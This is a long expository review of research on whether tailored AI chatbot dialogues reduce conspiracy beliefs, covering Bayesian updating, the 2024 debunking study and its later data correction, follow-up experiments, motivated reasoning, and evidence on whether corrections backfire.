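Everyone's odds fell by the same factor. The gap between the believer and the doubter shrank only from 70 points to 63, and the believer still thinks the theory is probably true. The person who started at 99 percent dropped only 3 points and might look closed-minded, but gave the recount as much weight as the others did. Bringing that person down to 50 percent would take several more pieces of evidence this good.

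The believer might also trust the recount less. Suppose the believer thinks that people who can rig machines can almost always rig a recount too, and so puts the chance of a match at 79 percent if the theory is true. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and belief falls by a tenth of a percentage point. Repeating that the totals match won't help. Explaining that observers from both parties watched every ballot might, because it answers the believer's reason for dismissing the recount. If the explanation lowers the 79 percent to 20, the believer ends up at 69 percent like anyone else who started at 90, which is the argument for evidence that addresses a person's own reasons.

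Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that evidence will move people in the intended direction, however. A believer who thinks a perfect match is more likely after fraud than after an honest count will become surer of the theory without breaking the rule. So neither parallel movement nor backfire would prove whether people are Bayesians. The view also assumes that people who disagree about a conclusion mostly agree on whether a piece of evidence supports it. And it applies to whatever people perceive as evidence, even if it is false. In their 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues found that an AI could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

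### The 2024 debunking study

Psychologists have usually explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they meet, such as certainty, control or feeling unique. If that is right, facts should do little to change believers' minds, because at some level they want to believe. Costello and colleagues tested this explanation against the possibility that earlier corrections had failed because they were too shallow and general. A language model can draw on extensive information about almost any theory and fit its reply to what the person has just written.

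Their first experiment recruited 1,055 Americans, with quotas to match the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories and did an unrelated task before describing their own. About 72 percent described a theory that met the criteria. The researchers told participants they would be talking to an AI, although earlier studies had found that people are less receptive to advice and corrections labeled as coming from AI.

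After three rounds of conversation, participants' belief in their chosen theory was 16.8 points lower in the debunking group than in the control group, which discussed something unrelated (95 percent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). Belief fell by about 21 percent in the debunking group and 1 percent in the control group. In the debunking group, 27.4 percent of participants ended below 50, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. Most participants therefore still leaned toward their theory, like the believer in the recount example.

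The researchers contacted the participants again after 10 days and after two months. Average belief did not differ significantly at either point from its level right after the conversation. About 14 percent did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their original ratings, the estimated effect would still be 12.7 points.

The second experiment, with 2,286 Americans, dropped the initial step of rating 15 conspiracy theories because it might have suggested ideas to participants. It also blocked copying and pasting, in case participants were using another AI to write their answers. The effect was 12.3 points, with belief falling by about 19 percent in the debunking group and 3 percent in the control group. The effect was 11 points in a smaller test with participants from Lucid, a survey supplier whose respondents tend to pay less attention.

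The dialogues reduced belief in theories with strong political content. Compared with the control group, belief fell by 10.6 points more for theories about fraud in the 2020 election and by 11.8 points more for theories about COVID-19. The researchers sorted the theories into 12 common types and found a significant drop in all but one.

Results among the most convinced are more mixed. The effect followed a U-shaped curve as people's initial certainty rose. Participants in the top tenth for general conspiracy belief, who endorsed nearly all of the 15 theories, dropped by 9.1 points relative to the control group. Those who called their theory extremely important to how they understood the world dropped by 5.8 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4), well under half the average effect. A second method, which estimates effects for people with similar combinations of traits, gave a median drop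 of 9.7 points for that group and no average increase in belief for any combination of traits.

These results are hard to reconcile with the threshold rule, which predicts that people who start far from the AI's position will become more certain of their original views. But the effect was weaker among people who cared most about their theory, which counts against the claim that evidence moves everyone by similar amounts.

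### The correction

In February 2026, the publisher of *Science*, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, gave the study its Newcomb Cleveland Prize. In June, the journal issued its expression of concern. According to Phelan, the researchers had learned that some values in the article were difficult to reproduce from the public data. When they investigated, they found the inconsistent screening and the stray rows. They gave the journal their raw data and a corrected analysis, which it began to evaluate. Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

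The corrected data record from September 2026 has 748 screened participants in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The percentages in the original article imply roughly 762 and 1,477 eligible people, so most of the drop in participants is in the second experiment. The revised abstract still reports that the reduction in belief was about 20 percent, lasted two months and occurred among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. The more detailed figures above come from the 2024 version.

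A rough calculation shows that the correction was always unlikely to overturn the main result. The number of people in the main analyses fell by 146, or about 7 percent. Suppose the original effect was 14 points, about the average of the two experiments, and the correction only removed people. Even if belief among those 146 people had dropped by 100 points, the most the scale allows, the effect among the rest would be about 8 points. The results for small groups are more fragile. For people who called their theory extremely important, the interval started at 0.3, so quite a small change in the data could make it cross zero.

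Replication with new participants is better evidence than any reanalysis. Dollman (2025) reexamined the original study in *Debunkbot Analysis* more than a year before the journal's notice, but a reanalysis of the public file starts from the same faulty rows. Brendan Nyhan, a Dartmouth political scientist who was not an author of the study, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. He also said journals should rerun the full analysis from authors' data and code before publishing.

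### Antisemitic theories, the 2020 election and breaking news

Members of the same research group have since tried the method on beliefs that look harder to change. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues), a report for the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested it on theories rooted in centuries of religious and ethnic prejudice. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports on Republicans, recruited shortly before the 2024 election, who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) covers dialogues held in the days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and after the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025.

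Each project compared the dialogue with an unrelated chat and with a weaker challenge to the belief. The table gives the extra drop, in points, in people's confidence in the theory they had described. The election row is from the second of two experiments.

| Belief | Participants | Compared with an unrelated chat | Compared with a weaker challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic theories | 1,224 | 13.1 | 9.3 (a warning that the belief is a dangerous conspiracy theory) |
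| Fraud in the 2020 election | 598 | 4.4 | 4.6 (an AI that denied the claim without giving facts) |
| Attempt on Trump | 472 | 7.0 | 5.6 (a fact sheet) |
| Assassination of Kirk | 1,042 | 7.5 | 6.5 (a fact sheet) |

The antisemitism experiment supports the idea that believers need individual answers. Participants who believed in the "Great Replacement", a supposed plot to replace white Christians, gave such varied arguments for it that 60 percent of the claims came from only one person each, too many for a leaflet to cover. The experiment also helps address the concern that participants simply gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. People who read a warning that their belief is a dangerous conspiracy theory could tell which answer that was, yet their ratings fell by only about 4 points. Rabb and colleagues conclude that this kind of compliance can't explain the dialogue's effect.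 That may be a little too strong, since a long and polite conversation could put more pressure on someone than a single statement. The dialogue's effect was weaker in the quarter of participants with the strongest antisemitic conspiracy beliefs.

The election results are the least encouraging. The drop of 4.4 points is less than half of what the 2024 study found for election theories, and in the preregistered sample it was only 3.1. Inattentive respondents probably don't fully explain the smaller drop, because the earlier test that found 11 points also recruited its participants from Lucid. The approaching election may have made the belief matter more to people. But the strongest deniers showed the largest decreases, the reverse of the pattern for antisemitic theories.

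Uneven dropout may have biased the first election experiment. Hopkins and colleagues report that about 15 percent of people left the chat in which the AI answered their evidence, compared with 7 percent of those whose AI merely denied the claim. If the people who left were those the AI annoyed, the results from those who stayed would overstate how persuasive it was. The second experiment doesn't have this problem, because similar shares left the tailored dialogue (14 percent) and a chat about cats and dogs (15 percent).

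The experiments on breaking news come closest to showing that dialogue with an AI moves people by similar amounts wherever they start. Republicans believed the conspiracy theories more strongly than Democrats did, but Costello and colleagues found no reliable difference between the parties in how much the dialogue moved them. The fact sheets lowered belief by only about a point more than an unrelated chat did. That fits the claim that general corrections don't address people's reasons, although people may also have paid less attention to a list than to a conversation.

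The results after the assassination attempt on Trump are harder to explain on this view. The public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives at the time, so the AI had few facts to offer. It relied less on evidence than it did in dialogues about older theories, and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending reliable sources. Belief still fell about as much as it did after Kirk's death, when more was known. A defender can fairly reply that pointing out the lack of evidence for a plot is itself a good argument, but this stretches "evidence" to include most sensible conversation.

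### What the experiments leave untested

The experiments show that tailored arguments reduce belief, but they don't show that the beliefs had lasted because people hadn't heard such arguments. To test this, researchers would need to measure how much good counter-evidence participants had seen before the study, and check whether those who had seen the most changed their minds the least. People who have already heard the best arguments against their theory and still believe it may respond to an AI much less than the average participant did.

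The participants were also volunteers who had signed up to answer surveys and were willing to describe their theory to researchers and discuss it with a machine. Someone who thinks universities and technology companies are part of the plot might never start the conversation. Rabb and colleagues say that getting people to talk to the chatbot is a central challenge. They warn that some people may see the chatbot as part of a conspiracy to influence them, which could strengthen their belief.

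The main outcome in every case is what participants say they believe, since no one can observe a belief directly. Participants may have reported the drop because they thought the researchers wanted it (demand characteristics), though the weaker challenges make this explanation less likely.

Finally, all of these experiments recruited Americans. Costello and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted institutions and generative AI more. The same arguments could have a much smaller effect in countries where people have good reason to distrust official accounts, but few researchers have tested this.

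## The view that important convictions resist argument

Debunking experiments report the average drop in belief across people who care about their theories to very different degrees. Suppose 1,000 believers talk to an AI. For 800 of them the theory is a passing interest, and their ratings fall by 15 points. The other 200 have friendships or a political identity built around it, and their ratings don't move. The average drop is 12 points, about what Costello and colleagues found in their second experiment. If the ratings of those 200 had risen by 5 points instead, the average drop would still be 11.

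Some researchers suspect real averages hide a split like this. They think people defend convictions tied to their identity because giving one up can mean losing friends, self-respect or years of effort. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, compare such attitudes to possessions that people have put time and thought into. Better evidence may not help much, because a committed person will work harder to find fault with it.

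Social judgment theory also relies on ego-involvement, but on this view, how much a person cares about their position matters more than the position itself. Taber and Lodge measured extremity of position and strength of feeling separately in their student samples, and the correlation between them was never above 0.20. Some students held extreme positions without much feeling, and some held moderate positions passionately. If this view is right, a passionate moderate will resist an argument that an indifferent extremist would accept, even if the moderate starts closer to it.

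### Motivated reasoning, step by step

In *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Kunda distinguished two kinds of goal that guide reasoning. Someone with an *accuracy goal* wants the right answer, like a buyer inspecting a used car. Someone with a *directional goal* wants a particular answer, like an owner who has just paid for the car and hopes the noise it makes is harmless. Both may look carefully, but the owner will prefer tests that the car is likely to pass. However, Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable, so an owner whose car won't start has to admit that something is wrong.

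Taber and Lodge's account starts with a feeling. A gun owner who sees the name of a gun-control group feels dislike before remembering anything the group has said. The dislike creates a directional goal, usually without the person noticing, and three biases follow:

- The *prior attitude effect*: arguments for the person's own side seem stronger than arguments against it.
- *Disconfirmation bias*: the person accepts friendly arguments more or less at face value, but spends time and effort attacking hostile ones.
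- *Confirmation bias*: when there is a choice, the person reads the friendly arguments.

After hearing equally from both sides, the gun owner can therefore think of more reasons to oppose gun control than before, and opposes it more strongly. If supporters of gun control also become more extreme, the result is *attitude polarization*. The theory predicts the largest effects among people who care most, because they have the strongest motive, and among those who know most, because they can think of more counterarguments. Taber and Lodge think people try to be fair but often can't, rather than that they lie to themselves.

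### The death penalty at Stanford

The most famous evidence comes from *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm, consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, students first read the result on a card and rated how much it had changed their mind. They then read about the method, critics' objections and the replies, judged the study's quality, and rated the change again. All the ratings ran from −8 to 8.

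Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the results. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher for how well it was conducted, while opponents rated the other study 1.8 points higher. The researchers varied which method was paired with which finding, so a preference for one method can't explain these ratings. The table shows how far students said each study had moved them toward supporting the death penalty.

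| What students had read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result only: deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result only: no deterrence | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Details and criticisms: deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Details and criticisms: no deterrence | +0.7 | −0.8 |

Both supporters and opponents of the death penalty said their views had shifted toward a study's finding when they had seen only the result. Their responses diverged after they read the details and criticisms, and opponents said that a study showing deterrence had turned them further against the death penalty. This fits disconfirmation bias, because the criticisms gave students reasons to reject findings they disagreed with.

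But Taber and Lodge find this evidence for polarization unconvincing because it rests on self-reports. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization when people reported how their own attitudes to capital punishment had changed, and it was generally stronger among those with extreme attitudes. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* distinguishes between people who move from a moderate position to an extreme one and people who start neutral and merely settle on a view. It found that movement from moderate to extreme was real but infrequent.

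### Reading both sides at Stony Brook

To get a direct measure, Taber and Lodge ran two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. The students answered six questions about gun control or affirmative action before and after reading arguments from real campaign groups and parties. Taber and Lodge chose these arguments because they suspected that earlier studies had used material too dull to provoke anyone. They also told students to set their feelings aside and be ready to explain the issue to others.

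In one task, students rated four arguments on each side. Those with strong views, and those who did best on a political knowledge quiz, generally thought their own side's arguments were better. Students with weak views or little knowledge mostly showed little or no such bias. The first two groups also spent 25 to 50 percent longer on opposing arguments. When students in the second experiment listed their thoughts about opposing arguments, almost all were attempts to refute them.

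In another task, students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with its source. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control opened an average of six from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

To test for polarization, Taber and Lodge calculated how students' final attitudes depended on their initial ones. A slope of 1 would mean that two students who started 10 points apart also ended, on average, 10 points apart. For the most knowledgeable third of those who rated arguments about affirmative action, the slope was 1.27, so a gap of 10 points grew to almost 13. Students with strong views and those who had judged or chosen arguments in the most biased way also polarized in most of the tests, but the least biased students did not.

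Regression to the mean can't explain these results, since it pulls the slope below 1. But there was no control group, so thinking about the issue for a while might have moved students' views apart just as much.

### Weapons in Iraq

Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010) included a group that received no correction. In autumn 2005, 130 undergraduates read a mock news report of a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. For a randomly chosen group, the article added that a CIA report had found no stockpiles of illicit weapons and no program to make them. All the students then rated their agreement with a statement that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion, but that Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed them.

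Among the 33 conservatives, 32 percent of those who saw no correction agreed, compared with 64 percent of those who saw one. Among the other 97 students, agreement was lower with the correction (13 percent) than without it (22 percent). This is backfire in the strict sense, but it appeared in only one subgroup, which was so small that a few answers account for the doubling. The statement's wording may also have contributed. A supporter of the war who has just read that Iraq had no weapons may think that Saddam must have hidden them, and the statement offered that explanation.

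In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment with 197 students, a shorter article and a simpler statement. This time the correction reduced the false belief among conservatives. Nyhan and Reifler then analysed the 34 students who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, of whom eight were right of centre. For committed conservatives in this group, the correction had no statistically significant effect, although the estimate was in the direction of backfire. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, describe this as a backfire effect. That description is too strong, because the result was null, the group was very small, and Nyhan and Reifler call the analysis post hoc.

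Backfire did appear on another topic in the 2006 study, Bush's claim that tax cuts had raised government revenue. Among 60 conservatives, 67 percent of those who read a correction agreed with the claim, compared with 36 percent of those who didn't. A third correction addressed the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research, which the researchers expected liberals to believe. It didn't change liberals' beliefs, but it didn't backfire either. Attributing the articles to Fox News or the New York Times made no significant difference. This counts against the idea that conservatives were just reacting to a newspaper they disliked, though Nyhan and Reifler admit that students may barely have noticed the name at the top of the page.

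### Disliking the evidence and still learning from it

Biased judgments of evidence are much easier to reproduce than polarization. When Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 procedure with 118 people online, supporters and opponents again preferred the study that supported their view, and again reported moving apart. Yet in the randomized part of the same experiment, both sides had moved toward the evidence.

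Under Bayes' rule, people can think poorly of a study and still learn from it. Suppose a woman is 90 percent sure that the death penalty deters murder. She thinks half of all studies are good and get the right answer 90 percent of the time, while the rest are no better than a coin toss. Then she reads a study that finds no deterrence. She now puts the chance that the study is good at 26 percent, because a good study would probably have agreed with her. If it had found deterrence, she would have put the chance at 62 percent. Like the Stanford students, she rates a study more highly when it agrees with her, yet her confidence in deterrence still falls from 90 percent to 79. If she then reads a study that does find deterrence, her confidence returns to 90 percent.

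So harsh judgments of unwelcome evidence can slow a change of mind without reversing it. Polarization requires something more, for instance that arguing against a study reminds a reader of reasons she had forgotten. Taber and Lodge concede that some of what they found might be better called "skepticism" than "bias", because it can be reasonable to trust a carefully considered view over new claims from political opponents. But they add that someone who distorts every piece of evidence until it fits can't learn from it.

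### Resistance in the debunking transcripts

Pete Brown, Claire Wardle and David Scales studied how participants in the debunking study by Costello and colleagues evaluated, engaged with and resisted the chatbot (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026, *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*). They analysed the study's public transcripts using statistical modelling and thematic analysis, in which researchers read texts closely and group passages by recurring ideas. Resistance was central among the participants most invested in a conspiracy theory.

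One theme was "negative anthropomorphism", in which people attribute human failings such as gullibility to the machine and dismiss it because of them. One participant told the AI that it interpreted "everything as sunshine and rainbows". Another was slow to trust official government sources. Of the participants the AI did not convince, some simply said so, while others were furious. "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses," one wrote. Some argued that liberals program all AI chatbots.

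These remarks are different kinds of resistance. *RESPER* (2021), a separate scheme for labelling persuasive conversations, has seven categories, including attacks on the source, counterarguments, requests for information and hesitance. The "pile of wires" remark would be an attack on the source there, which no further fact about the theory would answer. A sceptical question about the evidence is also resistance, but the AI can respond to it.

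The transcripts show that committed believers resisted the AI's arguments, as this view predicts, but it is harder to say whether resisting protected their beliefs. People who remain unconvinced for any reason tend to write objections, and an angry participant may still lower their rating a little. Believers can also distrust a machine or a government without defending their identity, for example when they dismiss a recount because they think officials rigged it. Wardle and colleagues warn that the conversations may have reinforced some people's beliefs. However, even people who called their theory extremely important had moved slightly toward the AI's position on average, compared with the control group.

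### Issues that people care about most

Defenders of the theory of motivated reasoning can reply that most experiments don't test people's most important convictions. In *The Fairest Test*, Yamil Velez imagines Lodge and Taber responding to studies in which people changed their views in line with the evidence. They would say that the beliefs weren't worth defending and that the information wasn't emotionally charged enough. A study that uses an article about one issue also includes both people who care deeply about that issue and people who don't care at all.

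Guess and Coppock ran an experiment on gun control days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when the issue was prominent, but it may still have mattered little to some participants. Velez and Liu explain that an issue's personal importance depends on people's interests, the groups they identify with and the values they cherish. They therefore used a language model to write arguments against each participant's most important position, and found polarization only when the arguments were vitriolic.

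The reply is weaker against the debunking study, where participants named their own theory and rated its importance. It still has some force, because the researchers asked for a conspiracy theory, which may not be what a person cares about most. Someone might describe doubts about the moon landing but hold deeper convictions about abortion or God.

It also applies to the evidence *for* the view. Taber and Lodge's participants were students earning course credit, and so were Nyhan and Reifler's. Nyhan and Reifler note that students tend to have poorly formed attitudes and to be easily influenced. Researchers also have to measure importance before the argument starts, as with ego-involvement in social judgment theory. Otherwise they can explain away any successful persuasion by saying that people didn't care enough.

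### People who would refuse the conversation

Even an experiment on people's deepest convictions would include only volunteers, and random assignment doesn't fix this, because it happens after people have agreed to take part. The Stony Brook students' choice of reading suggests that many believers would ignore a debunking chatbot if they could. In an interview published by To Vima, the advice for anyone who knows a conspiracy believer is to open the chatbot on a phone and try to get the believer to talk to it, but the believer still has to be willing.

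Suppose 40 percent of believers would accept such an offer and become 12 points less sure of their theory, while the rest would turn it down and stay as sure as before. Average belief across everyone offered the conversation would fall by only 4.8 points. The experiment could therefore measure the effect of the conversation accurately and still be a poor predictor of the effect of offering it.

It also doesn't show how those who declined would have responded. They might be busy people who would have changed their minds as much as anyone, or the most committed believers. The bias could also run the other way if people who love defending their theory are especially keen to argue with a machine. Researchers could learn more by offering the conversation to a random group and later surveying everyone in it, including those who declined. They could also vary the payment. If people who take part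 only for a large fee change their minds less than those who would do it for a small one, people who refuse whatever the fee may be even harder to persuade.

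## Whether corrections and opposing arguments backfire

Some people who talk to a debunking chatbot might come away surer of a false belief. For years, a similar worry about corrections shaped the advice psychologists gave to teachers, journalists and science communicators. Larger and better-measured experiments have since found very little backfire. The main exception is hostile arguments about the issues that matter most to a person, and even there the evidence is mixed.

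### Backfire and continued influence

*Worldview backfire* happens when correcting a claim that fits a person's outlook makes them believe the claim more. Motivated reasoning could cause this. Nyhan and Reifler reported it among conservatives who read that Iraq had no illicit weapons.

*Familiarity backfire* doesn't require the reader to be attached to the claim. Weeks after reading a leaflet that says vaccines do not cause autism, someone may remember vaccines and autism being mentioned together but forget the "not". The idea builds on the *illusory truth effect*, people's tendency to find a statement more believable if they have come across it before.

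The *continued influence effect* is much better established. A false claim still affects people's reasoning after a correction, though usually less than before, so this isn't backfire. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the standard test, in which participants read 10 to 15 short statements about an unfolding event. In a well-known version by Johnson and Seifert, a warehouse burns down, and an early statement suggests that carelessness was to blame, but a later one withdraws this. Even participants who remember the withdrawal still use carelessness to explain the fire.

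Suppose three groups rate how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that carelessness caused the fire. The numbers are invented.

| What the group read | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing about carelessness | 20 |
| The claim | 60 |
| The claim, then the correction | 40 |

The correction lowered belief in the claim from 60 to 40. Belief among people who never heard the claim is 20, and the remaining 20-point gap is the continued influence. The correction would have backfired if the group that read it had ended up above 60. Familiarity backfire is easiest to look for in people who read the correction without having heard the claim before. If their belief ended up above 20, the correction would have spread the claim.

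### Worldview backfire in larger experiments

Nyhan and Reifler's Iraq result was based on 33 conservatives. Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for backfire in five experiments covering 52 issues and more than 10,100 people. They chose polarized issues, where people had political reasons to reject the facts, but none of the corrections backfired.

This result is more impressive because it covers 52 issues. If the corrections had no effect, about one issue in 40 would still show a significant rise in false belief by chance at the usual threshold for statistical significance, so 52 issues should have produced about one. Wood and Porter found none, and concluded that people generally heed facts that challenge their ideology.

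Nyhan and Reifler also published a study of myths about the flu vaccine in 2015. Velez and Liu report that Kathryn Haglin directly replicated it in 2017 and did not find the backfire effect. Because she followed the original procedure, a different choice of issue or a milder correction can't easily explain her result.

Nyhan has since argued, in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021), that later research and media coverage exaggerated how general his backfire finding is and how much it explains. He writes that researchers increasingly agree that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

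### Repeating a myth in order to deny it

The best-known evidence for familiarity backfire comes from an unpublished experiment by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz. Participants read a flyer that set "myths" about the flu vaccine beside "facts". Half an hour later, they misremembered a substantial proportion of the myths as facts and viewed the vaccine less favourably than people who had not seen the flyer.

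Because of results like this, Stephan Lewandowsky and other psychologists advised communicators not to mention the myth, and to say that vaccinations save lives instead of saying that vaccines don't cause autism. Lewandowsky later wrote on the website Shaping Tomorrow's World that two studies he had worked on did not find the effect, and that repeating a myth while correcting it need not do harm.

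Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, then tested the case where the danger should be greatest, a false claim that the audience has never heard. They picked 12 obscure claims, six true (for example, that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn) and six false. One group saw the claims as social media posts. A second saw only fact-checks, which repeated each claim with a green tick and "TRUE" or a red cross and "FALSE". A third saw both, and a control group saw neither. The fact-checks gave no explanation, because an explanation would have made the correction easier to remember.

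A week later, participants answered questions that tested their belief in the claims without mentioning them. For example, they rated their agreement with the statement that Facebook was investing in promoting inoffensive language. In the first experiment, with 371 people, those who had seen only the fact-checks scored 5.40 out of 10 on the questions related to false claims, compared with 5.06 in the control group. This small familiarity backfire was statistically significant, but it did not appear when the researchers asked about the claims directly (4.39 compared with 4.38).

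The second experiment repeated the procedure with 939 people, and the effect disappeared. After a week, the scores were 4.99 with the fact-checks and 5.01 without. Participants who answered after only a one-minute word puzzle scored 3.65, so the bare red cross worked well at first but made no difference to how people reasoned a week later. Across three experiments with 1,718 people, Ecker and colleagues found substantial evidence against familiarity backfire.

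Studies of vaccine myths gave a similar result. A 2017 study by Pluviano and colleagues found that setting myths against facts increased false beliefs about vaccines. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated the test and added a list of myths simply labelled false, which should have been the riskiest format. No format raised false beliefs above those of the control group, immediately or seven days later, and the myths-and-facts format lowered them. Ecker and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of flu vaccine leaflets in which the myths-and-facts version worked best and the version that avoided the myths worked worst, the opposite of what the old advice implied.

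Distrust may be a greater risk than familiarity. In another experiment, 276 people read invented news reports, some of which contained a denial of something nobody had alleged. In one report, a city spokesperson said that building a stadium had not caused the budget deficit. When participants explained such events in their own words, they gave the denied cause more often if they had read a denial they had reason to doubt. When they used rating scales instead, the denial made no significant difference. The written answers may exaggerate the effect, because people who haven't read about a stadium hardly ever mention one, which leaves the score almost no room to fall.

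Becoming suspicious after a self-serving denial can also be reasonable. Someone who believes a company has programmed its AI to protect the powerful might see the AI's corrections as self-serving too.

### How unreliable ratings imitate backfire

The average rating can fall even when many people's ratings rise. A few of those people may really have become surer, but noise alone can produce a surprising number of increases.

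Suppose a correction lowers everyone's true belief by exactly 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Each rating also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, which means that about two thirds of ratings fall within 10 points of the person's true belief. Because both ratings are noisy, the change between them is noisier than either one. Its standard deviation is

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 points.

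A person scores higher afterwards whenever the noise adds more than the 5 points that the correction took away. The noise has a standard deviation of 14.1 points, so it must be more than about 0.35 standard deviations above average, which happens 36 percent of the time in a normal distribution. More than a third of the participants therefore seem to have become surer, even though the correction made all of them less sure.

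Asking more questions about the same belief makes the measurement less noisy. If the noise in each answer is independent, averaging four answers halves it, and averaging 16 cuts it to a quarter.

| Questions averaged | Noise in each score | Score higher after the correction | Score higher without a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 36% | 50% |
| 4 | 5 points | 24% | 50% |
| 16 | 2.5 points | 8% | 50% |

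With a single question, half of the people who read no correction would score higher, as the last column shows, so it is not alarming that 36 percent of those who read one would too.

In 2022, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in real ratings from two experiments, with 388 and 532 Americans. Participants rated each claim from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted only increases of at least two points, because someone undecided between 7 and 8 might choose either. In the first experiment, belief in a false claim rose by that much, on average, for about 13 percent of people who had read a correction and 24 percent of those who had not. In the second, the figures were 14 and 25 percent. In the invented example, a rise of at least 20 points would also be about half as common with the correction (4 percent) as without it (8 percent). The share of people whose belief increased was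 not significantly higher with a correction than without one for any of the 21 false claims.

Rating a claim twice can make it more familiar, and the control group's average belief rose slightly over the three weeks. The corrections might have seemed effective only because of this rise. Swire-Thompson and colleagues therefore also compared the corrected group's final ratings with the control group's first ratings, and belief was still much lower in the corrected group.

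Some claims seemed much more prone to backfire than others. In the first experiment, the share of corrected people whose belief rose ranged from about 5 percent for one claim to 32 percent for another. Belief rose more often after a correction when the control group had rated the claim less consistently. The correlations between this reliability and how often belief rose were −0.61 and −0.73 in the two experiments. How important people considered a claim, for themselves or for society, made no significant difference. Strongly believed claims did not backfire more often, and in the second experiment they backfired less often, as one would expect from regression to the mean.

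Unfamiliar claims did show more increases. One such claim was that Marmite, a salty British spread, is mostly made of meat. Americans who have never thought about Marmite may answer almost at random, and unfamiliarity explained little or nothing more once the analysis accounted for the reliability of the measures. Earlier studies fit the same explanation. In a review by the same group, half of the measures used a single question, but these accounted for 81 percent of the reported backfire effects.

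However, these experiments compared claims rather than people. A claim that most participants consider trivial could be very important to one of them, and an average importance score would not show this. Low reliability can also mean that people have no settled belief, not just that the question is faulty.

Noise can easily explain why some individuals' ratings rose. It is a weaker explanation for a difference between the averages of randomly assigned groups, because it is equally likely to shift that difference in either direction and can produce a large false backfire only if the groups are small.

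### The dispute over corrections of science claims

*A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) seems to contradict the encouraging findings about corrections. Chan and Albarracín statistically combined 205 results from 74 reports, with 60,861 participants, and concluded that attempts to correct false claims about science did not succeed on average. They later fixed errors in the data, which then contained 245 results, but the conclusion stayed the same.

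Their corrected average was *d* = 0.11, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a *d* of 0.11 is about 3 points.

Simmons (2025) explains in *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the research methods blog Data Colada, that this average mixes two different comparisons. How far a correction reduced belief in the false claim counts as positive, and how much of the claim's influence remained counts as negative. Simmons compares this to a dieter who wanted to lose 10 pounds and lost 5. Averaging the 5 pounds lost with the 5 pounds not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect.

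In the warehouse example, the correction scores +20 for the points it removed and −20 for the points that remained, which average to zero. If it had lowered belief only from 60 to 50, it would score +10 and −30, for an average of −10. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, call a negative value "a backfiring effect". But that correction would still have lowered belief by 10 points, so it would not have backfired in the ordinary sense.

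The average also depends on which comparison researchers made more often. If two studies measured the 20 points removed and one measured the 20 points remaining, the average would be about +7 instead of zero, even though the correction worked equally well in all three.

When Simmons separated the two kinds of result, corrections reduced belief by an average *d* of 0.48, and false claims kept an influence of 0.39. Simmons asks readers not to cite these figures as estimates, because the studies within each group still differ too much and some may be invalid. But the figures do show how two clear effects can cancel out. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), published in the same journal as the meta-analysis. They estimated that 35 percent of the papers they checked had cited the meta-analysis as evidence that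 corrections of science claims do little or nothing.

Chan and Albarracín reply that they never said corrections have no effect. Their estimate for the reduction in belief alone is 0.39, which they consider small compared with the 1.14 to 1.33 in an earlier meta-analysis that was not limited to science. They checked the same 52 papers as Butler and colleagues and found that six, not 18, described corrections as ineffective.

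They also defend pooling the results. Only 28 percent of the experiments allowed both comparisons, so using all of the results gave them more data for their main aim, learning what makes some corrections work better than others. The published results also seemed biased in both directions. Researchers who study corrections appeared to leave findings of weak corrections unpublished, while those who study continued influence appeared to leave findings of weak influence unpublished. Combining the two sets of results made the overall pattern look more balanced.

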